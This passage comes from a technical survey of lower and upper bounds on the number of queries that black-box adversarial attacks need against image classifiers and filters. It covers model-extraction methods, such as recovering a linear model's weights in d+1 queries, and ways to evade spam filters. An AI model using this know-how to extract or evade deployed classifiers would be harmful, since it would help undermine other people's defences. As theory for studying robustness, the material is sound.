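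Their proof uses bowls of the form ‖x − rω‖²/2, where ω is a corner of the cube with entries ±1. One can choose at least 2^(d/8) corners such that any two differ in at least d/8 entries. Inside the small cube that contains all the minima, any two bowls differ in value by at most 2dr². With normal noise, one query therefore gives at most (2dr²)²/(2σ²) = 2d²r⁴/σ² units of information for telling two bowls apart. Identifying one of 2^(d/8) candidates takes on the order of d units, so the algorithm needs on the order of σ²/(dr⁴) queries. If it picks the wrong one, its error is of order dr². Setting dr² = τ gives dσ²/τ² queries.

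Function values do worse than gradients here because a bowl-shaped function is flat near its minimum. Close to the minimum, the value changes in proportion to the square of the distance from it, while the gradient changes in proportion to the distance, so the gradient is easier to detect through noise.

Jamieson and colleagues also studied algorithms that learn only which of two points has the lower value. Random-search attacks use scores this way, since they keep a change only if it lowers the margin. With normal noise, the error depends on T in the same way as with full values, although their algorithm needs more queries by a further factor of about d². When the comparisons are reliable, the error can shrink exponentially, but no faster than exp(−cT/d) for some constant c.

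That factor of d comes from a counting argument. A deterministic algorithm that receives T yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^T different outputs. Suppose it must minimize ‖x − c‖²/2 to within τ, where c can lie anywhere in the unit ball. Each output is accurate enough only for values of c within √(2τ) of it, so covering the ball takes at least (2τ)^(−d/2) outputs. T must therefore be at least (d/2) · log₂(1/(2τ)), which is about 425,000 comparisons for ImageNet at τ = 0.01.

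### Why exact values need a different proof

An undefended classifier returns the same scores every time it receives the same input. Without noise, a single query separates with certainty any two functions that differ at the queried point, so the bounds on information per query no longer hold.

The construction with hidden signs shows how badly they can fail. Without the noise, the algorithm sees f_v(x) = a⟨v, x⟩ exactly and can query the point with entries 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The answer, divided by a, is ±1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8 ..., and every pattern of signs gives a different total, so one query reveals all d signs. A 32-bit number can hold only about 24 of them, but the theory of exact values allows unlimited precision. Lower bounds for exact values are stronger as a result, because an algorithm that receives the exact value can always round it, so the bounds also apply to a service that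 rounds its scores.

Until 2026, the best lower bound on the number of exact function values needed to minimize a Lipschitz convex function was of order min(d, 1/τ²), with M = R = 1. The same bound applies to algorithms that receive gradients, so it gave no evidence that values are worse than gradients. The best methods using only values needed about d times as many queries as the bound. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, dates this gap to 1996, when Vladimir Protasov published a deterministic method that needs on the order of d² values, up to logarithms.

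### Lipschitz convex functions with exact values

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, closed the gap up to logarithms. For convex functions on the unit ball with a fixed Lipschitz constant, let K = min(d, 1/τ²). Any algorithm that comes within τ of the minimum with probability at least 1/2 on every function needs at least

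c · dK / log K

exact values, where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The algorithm may be randomized and may choose each query in the light of all earlier answers.

The hard functions have the form

f(x) = max over i ≤ k of ⟨aᵢ, x⟩,

where a₁, …, a_k are random vectors with normal entries and lengths of about 1. Let s be their sum, which has a length of about √k. With constant probability, the minimum of f is at or below a constant multiple of −1/√k. The largest of k numbers is also at least their average, so f(x) ≥ ⟨s, x⟩/k. If f(x) is as low as −b/√k, then ⟨s, x⟩ is at most −b√k, and x must point substantially towards −s. Finding a good point therefore requires learning the direction of s.

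The proof tracks the algorithm's best guess of s, which is the average of s over all functions consistent with the answers so far. This posterior mean starts at zero because every direction is equally likely before the first query. To simplify the analysis, the proof assumes the algorithm also learns which of the k vectors produced each maximum, which can only help it. Each answer then fixes one weighted sum of the winning vector's entries and puts an upper limit on the sum with the same weights for every other vector.

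One exact answer can reveal a whole list of signs, but not a vector of real numbers, because one weighted sum of the vector's entries leaves the other d − 1 dimensions undetermined. Each aᵢ has a squared length of about 1 spread over d dimensions, so one sum accounts for about 1/d of it. Because the winner is the largest of k candidates, this share rises to order (log k)/d. The central lemma proves that, even after many adaptive queries, a query moves the posterior mean by at most this order in expected squared length.

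Successive moves of the posterior mean are uncorrelated, so after T queries its expected squared length is at most of order T(log k)/d. To point substantially towards −s, the algorithm needs this squared length to be comparable with that of s, which is about k. That takes at least on the order of dk/log k queries.

The argument so far covers deterministic algorithms on a randomly chosen function. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the same bound holds for its average performance over the functions. It must then do at least as badly as that average on some function. This step is Yao's principle. Choosing k of order min(d, 1/τ²) then gives the theorem.

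The lower bound changes form at τ = 1/√d. For larger τ, it grows as d/τ², so halving τ quadruples it. For any smaller τ, it stays at d²/log d, and Protasov's method matches it up to logarithms. The table gives these terms for M = R = 1, without constants or logarithms. Because the theorem's constant is unknown, the figures show the bound's scale and are not guaranteed minimums.

| Input | d | Accuracy at which the regime changes, 1/√d | d/τ² at τ = 0.1 | d² |
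|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 78,400 | 614,656 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 307,200 | 9.4 million |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 15.1 million | 22.7 billion |

Kerger independently reached the bound of order d²/log d by a different route, for deterministic algorithms only. His proof uses an opponent who answers each query so as to keep many functions possible, rather than choosing one function in advance. The functions are again maxima of linear pieces, with d/2 hidden vectors of d/2 entries each, or d²/4 hidden numbers in all. Each answer either removes one degree of freedom from one vector or rules out only a small fraction of the remaining possibilities. After fewer than about d²/log d queries, two functions still agree with every answer but have minima so far apart that no single output suits both. The opponent has to know how the algorithm will react to each answer,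 so this proof does not extend to randomized algorithms.

Kerger's theorem applies at an accuracy of 10⁻⁷/√d, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ImageNet. That is finer than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so the theorem matters for theory but not for real attacks. Kerger reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof, and he published a version that the proof checker Lean verified. Both results are recent preprints, but they agree at high accuracy through unrelated arguments, which is good evidence that the factor of d is unavoidable for this class.

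### Smooth nonconvex functions

A classifier's margin is not convex, so bounds on finding a point with a small gradient are closer to the attack setting than bounds for convex optimization. To show that the factor of d is unavoidable, these lower bounds would have to match the query counts of standard methods, which are of order dLΔ/τ² with exact values and d/τ⁴ with values that vary randomly.

Earlier lower bounds established the dependence on d and the dependence on τ separately, and separate bounds can't be multiplied together. If one theorem shows that an algorithm needs at least 3,072 queries because of the dimension, and another shows that it needs at least 100 because of the accuracy, together they prove only that it needs at least 3,072. They don't prove that it needs 307,200, because an algorithm might learn the useful directions once and reuse them at every step.

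Xia and Yuan (2026), in the October preprint *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, show that no score-only optimizer can avoid the factor of d in the worst case over functions that are L-smooth and M-Lipschitz. Let B = min(LΔ, M²). Finding a point with gradient norm at most τ takes at least on the order of dB/τ² exact function values, or dM²B/τ⁴ values of randomly sampled functions. When LΔ is at most M², the first bound matches the known upper bound up to a constant. The second has the same d/τ⁴ dependence as Ghadimi and Lan's guarantee. Both bounds hold for randomized algorithms that may query and return any point, and the second holds even if the algorithm can evaluate the same sampled function any number of times.

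The construction is a sequence of about B/τ² stages, each with its own hidden direction. The algorithm must complete every stage before it can reach a small gradient, and information from one stage does not help in the next. Each stage takes on the order of d exact values, so the total is on the order of d · B/τ². The dimension must be large enough to hold all the hidden directions, so the theorem requires d to exceed a constant times (B/τ²) · log(2 + B/τ²) in the exact case.

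The main difficulty is to rule out shortcuts, such as jumping ahead to a late stage, finding an unintended flat point elsewhere, or learning about several stages from one value. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier obtained the same product for sampled functions, but only for algorithms confined to a ball. Its functions contain a linear slope that keeps falling outside the ball, so they have no lowest value over the whole space. Xia and Yuan needed new functions to remove the restriction.

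The scores of a ReLU network are nonconvex and have kinks. For such functions, the usual goal is to find a point where some weighted average of the gradients within a small radius has length at most τ. According to Xia and Yuan's survey of earlier results, randomized methods reach this goal with a number of queries proportional to d, while deterministic methods that use exact function values need a number exponential in d once τ is small enough.

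### Very smooth functions and noise

Extra smoothness might be expected to reduce the cost of dimension, since it makes finite differences more accurate. For noisy values, it does so only in part. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied strongly convex functions with smoothness of order β > 2, where a larger β means that higher derivatives also change in a controlled way. With fresh normal noise on every value, the number of queries needed is of order

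d² · τ^(−β/(β−1)).

As β grows, the exponent of 1/τ falls from 2 towards 1, which is the rate with noisy gradients. The factor of d² remains.

The hard functions are the bowl ‖x‖² with a slight tilt inside a small ball of radius h, in a direction given by d hidden signs. The functions are identical outside the ball, so queries there give no information about the signs. A query inside the ball can be very sensitive to one sign, but not to all of them at once. The squared changes in value from flipping each sign add up to at most order h^(2β)/d, which averages h^(2β)/d² per sign. Learning a typical sign therefore takes on the order of d²/h^(2β) queries. Getting many signs wrong causes an error of order h^(2β−2), and setting this equal to τ gives the formula.

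An automated research system produced almost all of the proof, and according to the preprint there are no plans to submit it to a journal. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) independently obtains the same factor of d². It also shows that the power of d falls to between 3/2 and 5/3, depending on β, under a stricter form of smoothness. The ordinary form limits how fast the derivatives change along any particular directions, while the stricter one limits the total change over all combinations of coordinates.

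These results apply to a defended model that adds independent noise to every score. They do not show that an attacker needs d² queries against an ordinary classifier, which returns the same scores each time it is given the same input.

### What the bounds leave open for attacks

The theorems concern the hardest function in a class, which an image classifier need not be. A ReLU network could compute one of these hard functions exactly, the maximum of thousands of unrelated linear functions, but there is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce it. An attacker may also know how image classifiers typically behave, whereas the proofs draw the hidden directions so that no direction is a better first guess than any other.

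The bounds also measure performance differently from attack papers. An algorithm fails the minimax criterion if it does badly on one function in the class, but attack papers count an attack as strong if it fools a model on 90% of images within 10,000 queries, however many queries the remaining 10% would need.

Even for a fixed function, an attacker has an easier goal than the one in the convex theorems. Those theorems require a value within τ of the minimum, for τ below some unspecified constant, while an attacker needs only a negative margin. Suppose the margin on an ImageNet picture is 2 and linear in the input, and the best perturbation within an ℓ2 budget would lower it by 40. The attacker then needs a direction that achieves only 5% of the maximum decrease. With exact values along q orthogonal random directions, the attacker can estimate a direction whose cosine with the best one is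 typically √(q/d), so about 376 directions suffice. Achieving 99% would take about 147,500.

The nonconvex bounds have a similar limitation. They count the queries needed to reach a point where the gradient is small, but an attack can cross the decision boundary without getting near such a point.

Crossing the boundary becomes nearly the same task as minimizing the margin when the boundary lies close to the lowest margin the budget allows. If the margin is built from the maximum of random linear functions in Zhang and colleagues' July construction, and the threshold is slightly above the minimum, an attacker would have to find a nearly optimal point to cross the boundary. The attacker should therefore need about as many queries as an optimizer.

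## Lower bounds on the queries needed to find adversarial examples

Lower bounds on optimization don't determine how many queries an attack needs, because an attacker can cross a decision boundary long before reaching a minimum. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as the best possible white-box attacker. It treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. Its theorems assume that the model returns only a label, so their relevance to score-based attacks depends on how much more a score can reveal.

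### What the attacker must achieve

The setting has two classes that do not overlap, and every input x has a correct label h(x). A learning algorithm receives m random training examples and produces a classifier f. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of inputs, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not which training examples or random numbers the algorithm used.

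The attacker first sends up to q inputs to f, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and learns only which of the two classes f assigns to each. Then, without further queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation map p, which sends every input x to a point p(x) at most ε away in ℓ2 distance. The map's adversarial error is the probability that f(p(x)) ≠ h(x) for a random input x, where h(x) is the correct label of x. The best possible adversarial error is the probability that f assigns a label other than h(x) somewhere within ε of x. It includes inputs that f gets wrong without any attack, so it equals one minus the true robust accuracy.

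An attack succeeds if its map reaches at least half of the highest possible adversarial error. If an ideal attacker could make a classifier err on 60% of inputs, for example, the map has to make it err on at least 30%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, q, at which some attacker succeeds for at least 99% of training samples. Both thresholds are conventions, and some theorems use different ones.

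The definition would be trivial if the attacker knew the training sample, because they could rerun a deterministic training algorithm, obtain f exactly and compute the best map without any queries. An attacker with unlimited queries learns f everywhere and becomes a white-box attacker. Głuch and Urbanke modelled the two phases on a known type of attack, in which the attacker uses queries to label a set of inputs, trains a substitute model on them, and attacks the original model with adversarial examples that fool the substitute.

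### Counting the maps an attacker can reach

The earlier counting argument for comparisons also applies here. A deterministic attacker that receives q yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^q different perturbation maps.

Let s be the largest share of classifiers against which any single map succeeds, counting each classifier in proportion to the probability that training produces it. Together, the 2^q maps succeed against a share of at most 2^q · s. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability at least 1 − κ therefore needs 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ, which gives

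q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ)/s ).

Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the attacker's chance of success. So if no map works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke reach the same inequality through entropy, which measures how unpredictable the decision boundary is to someone who knows everything except the training sample and the random numbers. Their rule of thumb is that an attack needs more queries when this entropy is higher.

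The only remaining difficulty is bounding s. If one map fools most of the classifiers that training could produce, s is close to 1 and the bound vanishes. This happens when adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models, because the attacker can then draw their own training sample, train a copy and use the copy's best map without any queries. A useful bound therefore requires proving that no single map fools most of the classifiers the learning algorithm could produce.

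### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke place the two classes on parallel line segments in the plane, each of length m and a distance z apart. They draw about 2m training examples, which lie about one unit apart on each segment, and allow perturbations of length z/10.

The classifier can misclassify a point in the middle of a wide gap between training examples on the upper segment, because the closest example may lie on the lower segment. If examples completely covered the lower segment, the classifier would misclassify a point on the upper segment when both its neighbours there were more than z away. Moving the point straight down by z/10 reduces the required distance to about 0.89z. The probability of such a gap around a random point is about e^(−2z) without the move and e^(−1.79z)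 with it. For z = 3, the probabilities are 0.25% and 0.47%.

The straight move needs no queries, since it is the same for every training sample. An attacker who knows where the gaps are can do better by also moving points sideways, towards the middle of the nearest wide gap. The proof shows that, for large enough z, this increases the adversarial error by a constant factor. It also shows that any fixed map does at most slightly better than the straight move, except on a share s of training samples that shrinks exponentially with m. The counting inequality then gives a lower bound of order m queries.

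This theorem requires the attacker to reach a share 1 − λ of the best error, instead of the standard half, and to succeed for 90% of training samples. Here λ depends on z and may be small. The number of queries grows with m because the number of gaps is proportional to m and an answer in one place gives no information about gaps elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions.

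On the same task, they expect a linear classifier to be far easier to attack. Its decision boundary is a line, and an attacker can locate two points on it by binary search, so the number of queries doesn't grow with m. A support vector machine, which picks the line farthest from both classes, would run almost exactly halfway between the segments. No perturbation of length z/10 could then cross it, so there would be no adversarial examples of that size to find.

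### Quadratic networks on concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their quadratic network has a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. In suitably rotated coordinates v₁, …, v_d, it computes Σ αᵢvᵢ² − 1, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1.

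After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 αᵢ were outside this range. It still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, because the deviations mostly cancel at a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues used a normal approximation to estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. But points near the axes whose αᵢ are furthest outside the range are adversarial examples.

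They also proved that, for any model that errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d. If the model errs on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10, while the spheres are 0.3 apart. A model can withstand an unlimited attacker using perturbations comparable to that gap only if its error rate is exponentially small in d.

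Głuch and Urbanke asked whether limiting an attacker's queries helps the defender. For a constant error rate, they studied a simpler set of errors than the trained network's, a single spherical cap that covers 1% of one of the two spheres and points in a random direction. The budget ε is just large enough for an ideal attacker to move half of that sphere's points into the cap. On the inner sphere, ε is about 2.33/√d.

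The lower bound of order d relies on the fact that no single map can be nearly perfect for two caps whose directions are nearly perpendicular. A fixed share of the sphere's points can reach either cap but not the region where they overlap, and the map can send each of these points to only one cap. In high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to a given one, so the share s of directions for which a single map works is exponentially small in d.

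The constant in this bound is very small. The proof treats directions within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular as nearly perpendicular. In 500 dimensions, about 48% of directions fall outside that band, so the argument gives no bound. It gives a bound of about two queries at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and about 110 at ImageNet's 150,528. A sharper proof might raise these figures.

An attack with order d queries also exists. The attacker queries random points on each sphere, averages the points that the classifier gets wrong, and moves every input towards that average. Each misclassified point has a small component along the cap's axis and is otherwise random, so averaging more of them reduces the noise. About d/7 misclassified points give the average a cosine of roughly 0.7 with the axis, enough to achieve about half of the best adversarial error. At an error rate of 1% and d = 500, finding that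 many takes about 7,000 queries per sphere. The method would be impractical against the network with an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, since random queries would almost never hit an error.

The upper and lower bounds have the same order but apply to different levels of attack success. The attack reaches half of the best error, while the lower bound covers only attackers who come within an unspecified small factor of the best error. The step from caps to trained networks is a conjecture.

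| Model of the errors | Queries needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One cap, nearly the best error | At least order d | Proved |
| One cap, half of the best error | At most order d | Proved |
| k caps in independent random directions | At least order d | Follows from an unproved "cap conjecture" |
| k caps with prescribed relative positions | At least order d/k | Follows from the same conjecture |
| Trained quadratic network with 1% error | At least as many as for these cap models | Conjectured |
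| Trained quadratic network | At most order d² | Expected, because about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid |

The cap conjecture states that finding one small cap still takes order d queries even if the attacker only has to succeed rarely and reach a small share of the best error. The third row follows because an attacker facing one cap can simulate the other k − 1 and compute their answers without querying. This simulation fails when the caps' positions depend on each other. The attacker then needs k queries to simulate each query to the full set of caps, which weakens the bound to d/k. A quadratic network's errors lie along perpendicular axes, so caps with prescribed relative positions seem to model it most closely. With several hundred bad axes out of 500, d/k is close to 1 and the bound is nearly trivial.

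### Adding randomness to a classifier

If unpredictable boundaries protect a model, a defender could deliberately make its boundaries unpredictable. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) had already described such a defence. It cuts the input space at random into cells whose diameter is at most g, the distance between the two classes. The new classifier gives every input in a cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in that cell.

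Each cell contains data from only one class, because the classes are at least g apart. The majority label is wrong only if the original classifier errs on at least half of the cell's data, so the overall error at most doubles. Randomized smoothing, an older defence that takes a majority vote under random noise, has no such guarantee. In one example, the data lie on two separate discs, and the original classifier outputs one label inside the first disc and the other everywhere else. It makes no errors, but with enough noise the smoothed version outputs the second label everywhere and gets half of the data wrong.

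An attacker who does not know where the cells lie cannot tell which small moves cross into a cell with the wrong label. In the 2020 paper, the resulting bound on the number of queries is of order

g / (√d · ε).

This bound is too weak for images. Two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are at most √d apart in ℓ2 distance, so g cannot exceed √d, and the bound is at most of order 1/ε. For the ℓ2 budget of ε = 5 used in the ImageNet tests of Square Attack, the bound is at most 0.2 queries, ignoring the unspecified constant. The general version of the defence also needs unlabelled data to compute the majority in each cell.

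### A bound that grows with accuracy

Let r be the classifier's ordinary error and a its best possible adversarial error. The theorem assumes that, for at least 99% of training samples, the ordinary error is at most r and the adversarial error at least a. It also assumes that, for every point within ε of the data, the probability that training produces a classifier that errs at that point is at most C · r. Under these conditions,

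q ≥ log₂( a / (3Cr) ).

To bound s, the proof considers a map fixed before training. For each input, the classifier errs at the new position with probability at most Cr over the training samples, so the map's adversarial error averages at most Cr. By Markov's inequality, this error reaches a/2 for at most a fraction 2Cr/a of the samples. This fraction bounds s, and allowing for samples that violate the assumptions raises the bound to 3Cr/a.

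For a = 0.5, r = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, the ratio a/(3Cr) is 1.67 × 10¹⁹ and its base-2 logarithm is 63.9, so the attacker needs about 64 queries. Głuch and Urbanke attribute these values to the quadratic network on the spheres, with ε ≈ 0.18. However, Gilmer and colleagues measured the distance of 0.18 on a different model, a network with ReLU units, as the average distance to an error on the inner sphere.

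Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to the quadratic network at ε = 0.1 and obtain a lower bound of log₂(0.2/(9Cr)) queries, or about 61 for the same error and C = 1. This bound requires further assumptions, including that the network errs equally often on the two spheres.

In this theory, a more accurate classifier is also more robust, because rarer errors are harder to find. The gain is only logarithmic, though, since halving the error adds one query to the bound. For a classifier with 5% ordinary error that an ideal attacker could fool on every input, the bound with C = 1 is log₂(1/0.15), or fewer than three queries.

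The assumption about C is also doubtful for image classifiers. If 30% of separately trained networks misclassify the same perturbed photograph, then Cr must be at least 0.3, and the bound is below one query even if a = 1. The assumption excludes adversarial examples that carry over between models, but the substitute-model attack behind the definition depends on them.

### From labels to scores

The counting argument extends directly to richer answers. If each answer carries b bits, q answers can form at most 2^(bq) sequences, and the bound becomes

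q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ)/s ) / b.

A 32-bit floating-point score has about 24 bits of precision. With b = 24, the bound of 64 queries falls to 64/24 ≈ 2.7, so the attacker needs at least three. The reduction is large even for less generous interfaces:

| What one answer contains | Bits per answer | Bound of 64 queries becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | 1 | 64 |
| One of 1,000 labels | 10 | 7 |
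| One probability, rounded to four decimals | 13.3 | 5 |
| One 24-bit score | 24 | 3 |
| Ten 24-bit scores, as on CIFAR-10 | 240 | 1 |

These numbers do not imply that three queries are enough, because dividing by b treats every bit of a score as useful to the attacker. Most of those bits may describe the queried input and reveal little about where the errors are. The lower bounds built on hidden directions avoid this problem by limiting how much an exact value can reveal about the unknown direction. Głuch and Urbanke's counting argument has no such step, so it gives no bound when scores have unlimited precision.

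Bounds of order m and d keep that order when divided by 24, but their constants still matter. The proof for one cap gives about 110 label queries at ImageNet's dimension, and dividing by 24 reduces that to about five.

An attacker who receives exact logits can recover the whole quadratic network. Its logit is a quadratic function of the 500-dimensional input, with 125,250 unknown coefficients and one unknown constant, so the attacker can query 125,251 suitable inputs and solve a system of linear equations. Finding the exact gradient at a single input takes only 1,000 queries, because central differences have no error on a quadratic function.

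For language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a bound of the same form and finds that the number of queries adaptive attacks need is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks.

### One map for all inputs, or one attack per image

A score-based attack normally starts from a particular image and makes its queries near it. In Głuch and Urbanke's definition, the attacker makes all their queries first and must then have a map that covers every possible input. Making 100 queries for each of 10,000 test images therefore counts as a million queries, and a lower bound of 64 would require only 0.0064 queries per image. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that one could also ask how many queries it takes to attack a given point. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) expresses the query count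 in terms of the number of points to attack, but it requires a perfect adversary, one that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

The nearest-neighbour result depends on the requirement of a single map. To attack one point on the two-segment task, the attacker can query a grid of positions within z/10 of it. The size of the grid depends on how finely the attacker wants to search, but not on m. The single map takes order-m queries because the attacker has to find the gaps along the whole length of the segments.

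The accuracy bound still holds after this change. For one input, q yes-or-no answers lead to at most 2^q final perturbed inputs, and the classifier errs on each with probability at most Cr, so the attack succeeds with probability at most 2^q · Cr. With r = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, the attacker needs at least log₂(0.5 × 10²⁰), or about 65, queries for that input alone to succeed against half of the classifiers that training could produce. With 24-bit scores, the minimum again falls to three.

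## Attacks with a guaranteed number of queries

Some attacks are guaranteed to succeed within a bounded number of queries. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the model, and the simplest guarantee is for linear models.

### Linear models that return scores

An attacker can fully recover a two-class model with a linear margin in d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input values. The margin is f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, with d unknown weights and an unknown bias b. Querying an all-black image, x = 0, returns b, and querying an image with value i set to 1 and every other value set to 0 returns wᵢ + b. This takes 785 queries on MNIST, 3,073 on CIFAR-10 and 150,529 on ImageNet. The number is the same with more than two classes, because each query returns the scores of all classes. Any other d + 1 images also work if the resulting linear equations have a unique solution.

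A linear function has no curvature, so the attacker can use the widest possible trial step. If the service rounds its scores to four decimals, each recovered weight is off by at most 0.0001. For a weight vector of length 1 on ImageNet, this maximum error is about 4% of a typical weight.

Once the weights w are recovered, later attacks need no queries. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight and lowers the margin by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. With an ℓ2 budget, it moves a distance ε directly against w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. Both figures ignore the limits of the pixel range. The attacker can also compute in advance which images the attack will succeed on. Spread over 10,000 ImageNet images, the recovery takes about 15 queries per image. For a single image, full recovery usually takes more queries than necessary, since a rough estimate of w is often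 enough to cross the boundary.

### Linear and convex classifiers that return labels

Lowd and Meek (2005) studied the same problem for an attacker who sees only labels. In their example, a spammer wants to send a message a that the filter blocks, and knows one message that it passes. The spammer can query any point in the feature space. The distance from a to a modified message x is the weighted ℓ1 distance Σ cᵢ|xᵢ − aᵢ|, where cᵢ is the weight on changing feature i by one unit. The goal is to find a message that the filter passes and whose distance from a is at most 1 + τ times that of the closest such message.

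An attacker cannot learn the scale of w from labels, because doubling w and b changes no label, but can locate the boundary by binary search along a line between a blocked and a passed message. Let N be the number of binary-search steps needed for the required accuracy. For example, if the lowest cost lies between 1 and 1,000, ten steps narrow it down to within 1%. Lowd and Meek locate a point on the boundary and then run one line search per feature to estimate the weights, which takes on the order of N · d queries in total.

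*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the problem to any classifier for which the blocked or the passed region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. These classifiers include linear filters and anomaly detectors that pass everything inside a sphere.

If the blocked region is convex, the attacker only needs to test messages that change a single feature. The messages that cost at most C form an ℓ1 ball centered on a, and each of the ball's 2d corners changes one feature. If the filter blocks all the corners, it also blocks the whole ball, because the blocked region is convex, so the lowest cost exceeds C. If the filter lets any corner through, the lowest cost is at most C. Binary search on C then finds a nearly optimal message. Checking every corner at every step takes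 order N · d queries. A variant that searches one direction for several steps before checking the others takes order N + √N · d. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than max(d, N) queries.

If the passed region is convex, testing only the ball's corners fails, because the region can touch the ball between them. The attacker instead draws random points from the passed region by a random walk and repeatedly cuts away a part that cannot contain messages closer to the original. The number of queries is still polynomial in d, but far too large for images.

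The table uses τ = 1%, N = 10 and the dimension of MNIST. The counts omit constants in every row except the first, and the count in the last row also omits logarithms.

| Access | Assumption | Goal | Queries | At d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Linear | Exact weights and bias | d + 1 | 785 |
| Labels | Linear | Within 1% of the lowest ℓ1 cost | N · d | 7,840 |
| Labels | Convex blocked region | Within 1% of the lowest ℓ1 cost | N + √N · d | 2,489 |
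| Labels | Convex passed region | Within 1% of the lowest ℓ1 cost | d⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The methods of Nelson and colleagues find one message that evades the classifier with little change, and they leave most of the boundary unknown. Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries.

The guarantee depends heavily on measuring distance in ℓ1. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants to minimize ℓ2 distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with d. The largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ1 ball has 1/√d times its radius, so checking the ℓ1 ball's corners determines the ℓ2 distance only to within a factor of √d, or 388 on ImageNet. Deep networks pose a more basic problem, since none of their class regions is guaranteed to be convex.

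### Perfect adversaries and witness sets

Under Głuch and Urbanke's definition, an attack succeeds if it achieves half of the best possible adversarial error. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner consider a much stricter standard in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their perfect adversary queries the labels of a classifier from a known class and must succeed on every vulnerable input, whichever classifier in the class it attacks.

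A perfect adversary must be able to rule out adversarial examples from a limited number of query answers. A witness set for an input x is a set of points whose labels determine whether x has an adversarial example, for every classifier in the class. For example, with linear classifiers in the plane and an ℓ1 budget of 1, the allowed region is a diamond centered at x. Any straight boundary that cuts into the diamond separates at least one corner from x, so x and the four corners form a witness set.

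With an ℓ2 budget the region is a disc, and no finite witness set exists, because a straight line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. A finite set is enough if the answer may be wrong for inputs whose nearest adversarial example lies between 1 and 1.01 away. The attacker can then query the corners of a regular 23-sided polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.01.

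A non-adaptive adversary chooses all its queries before seeing any answer. If it is also perfect, meaning that it returns an adversarial example exactly when one exists, then its queries for an input x form a witness set. Its output depends only on the labels at those points, so the labels must determine whether an adversarial example exists. This argument does not apply directly to an adaptive adversary, whose queries depend on the classifier.

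An ℓ∞ region in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and a linear boundary can cut off any one of them alone. A witness set for linear classifiers must therefore contain every corner, so a non-adaptive perfect adversary that sees only labels needs at least 2⁷⁸⁴ queries for one MNIST image. If the adversary sees scores, 785 non-adaptive queries are enough to recover the classifier and so find an adversarial example for every image that has one.

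Witness sets also let an outside auditor measure robustness without seeing the weights. The auditor draws random inputs and checks the witness set of each. In the diamond example, the auditor can estimate the robust accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, using 738 inputs and 3,690 queries.

Ashtiani and colleagues connect perfect adversaries to robust learning, where the goal is a classifier that is correct everywhere within the allowed region around each input. Their theorem assumes that some classifier in the class achieves this perfectly, and that there is a perfect adversary that queries only inside the allowed regions and uses a fixed number of queries per input. The learner adds every point this adversary would query to the training set, with its correct label. A classifier that gets every point in the enlarged set right gives the adversary the same answers as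 the perfectly robust classifier would, so the adversary finds no errors. Because a perfect adversary would find any error that exists, the classifier has none in the allowed regions around the training inputs.

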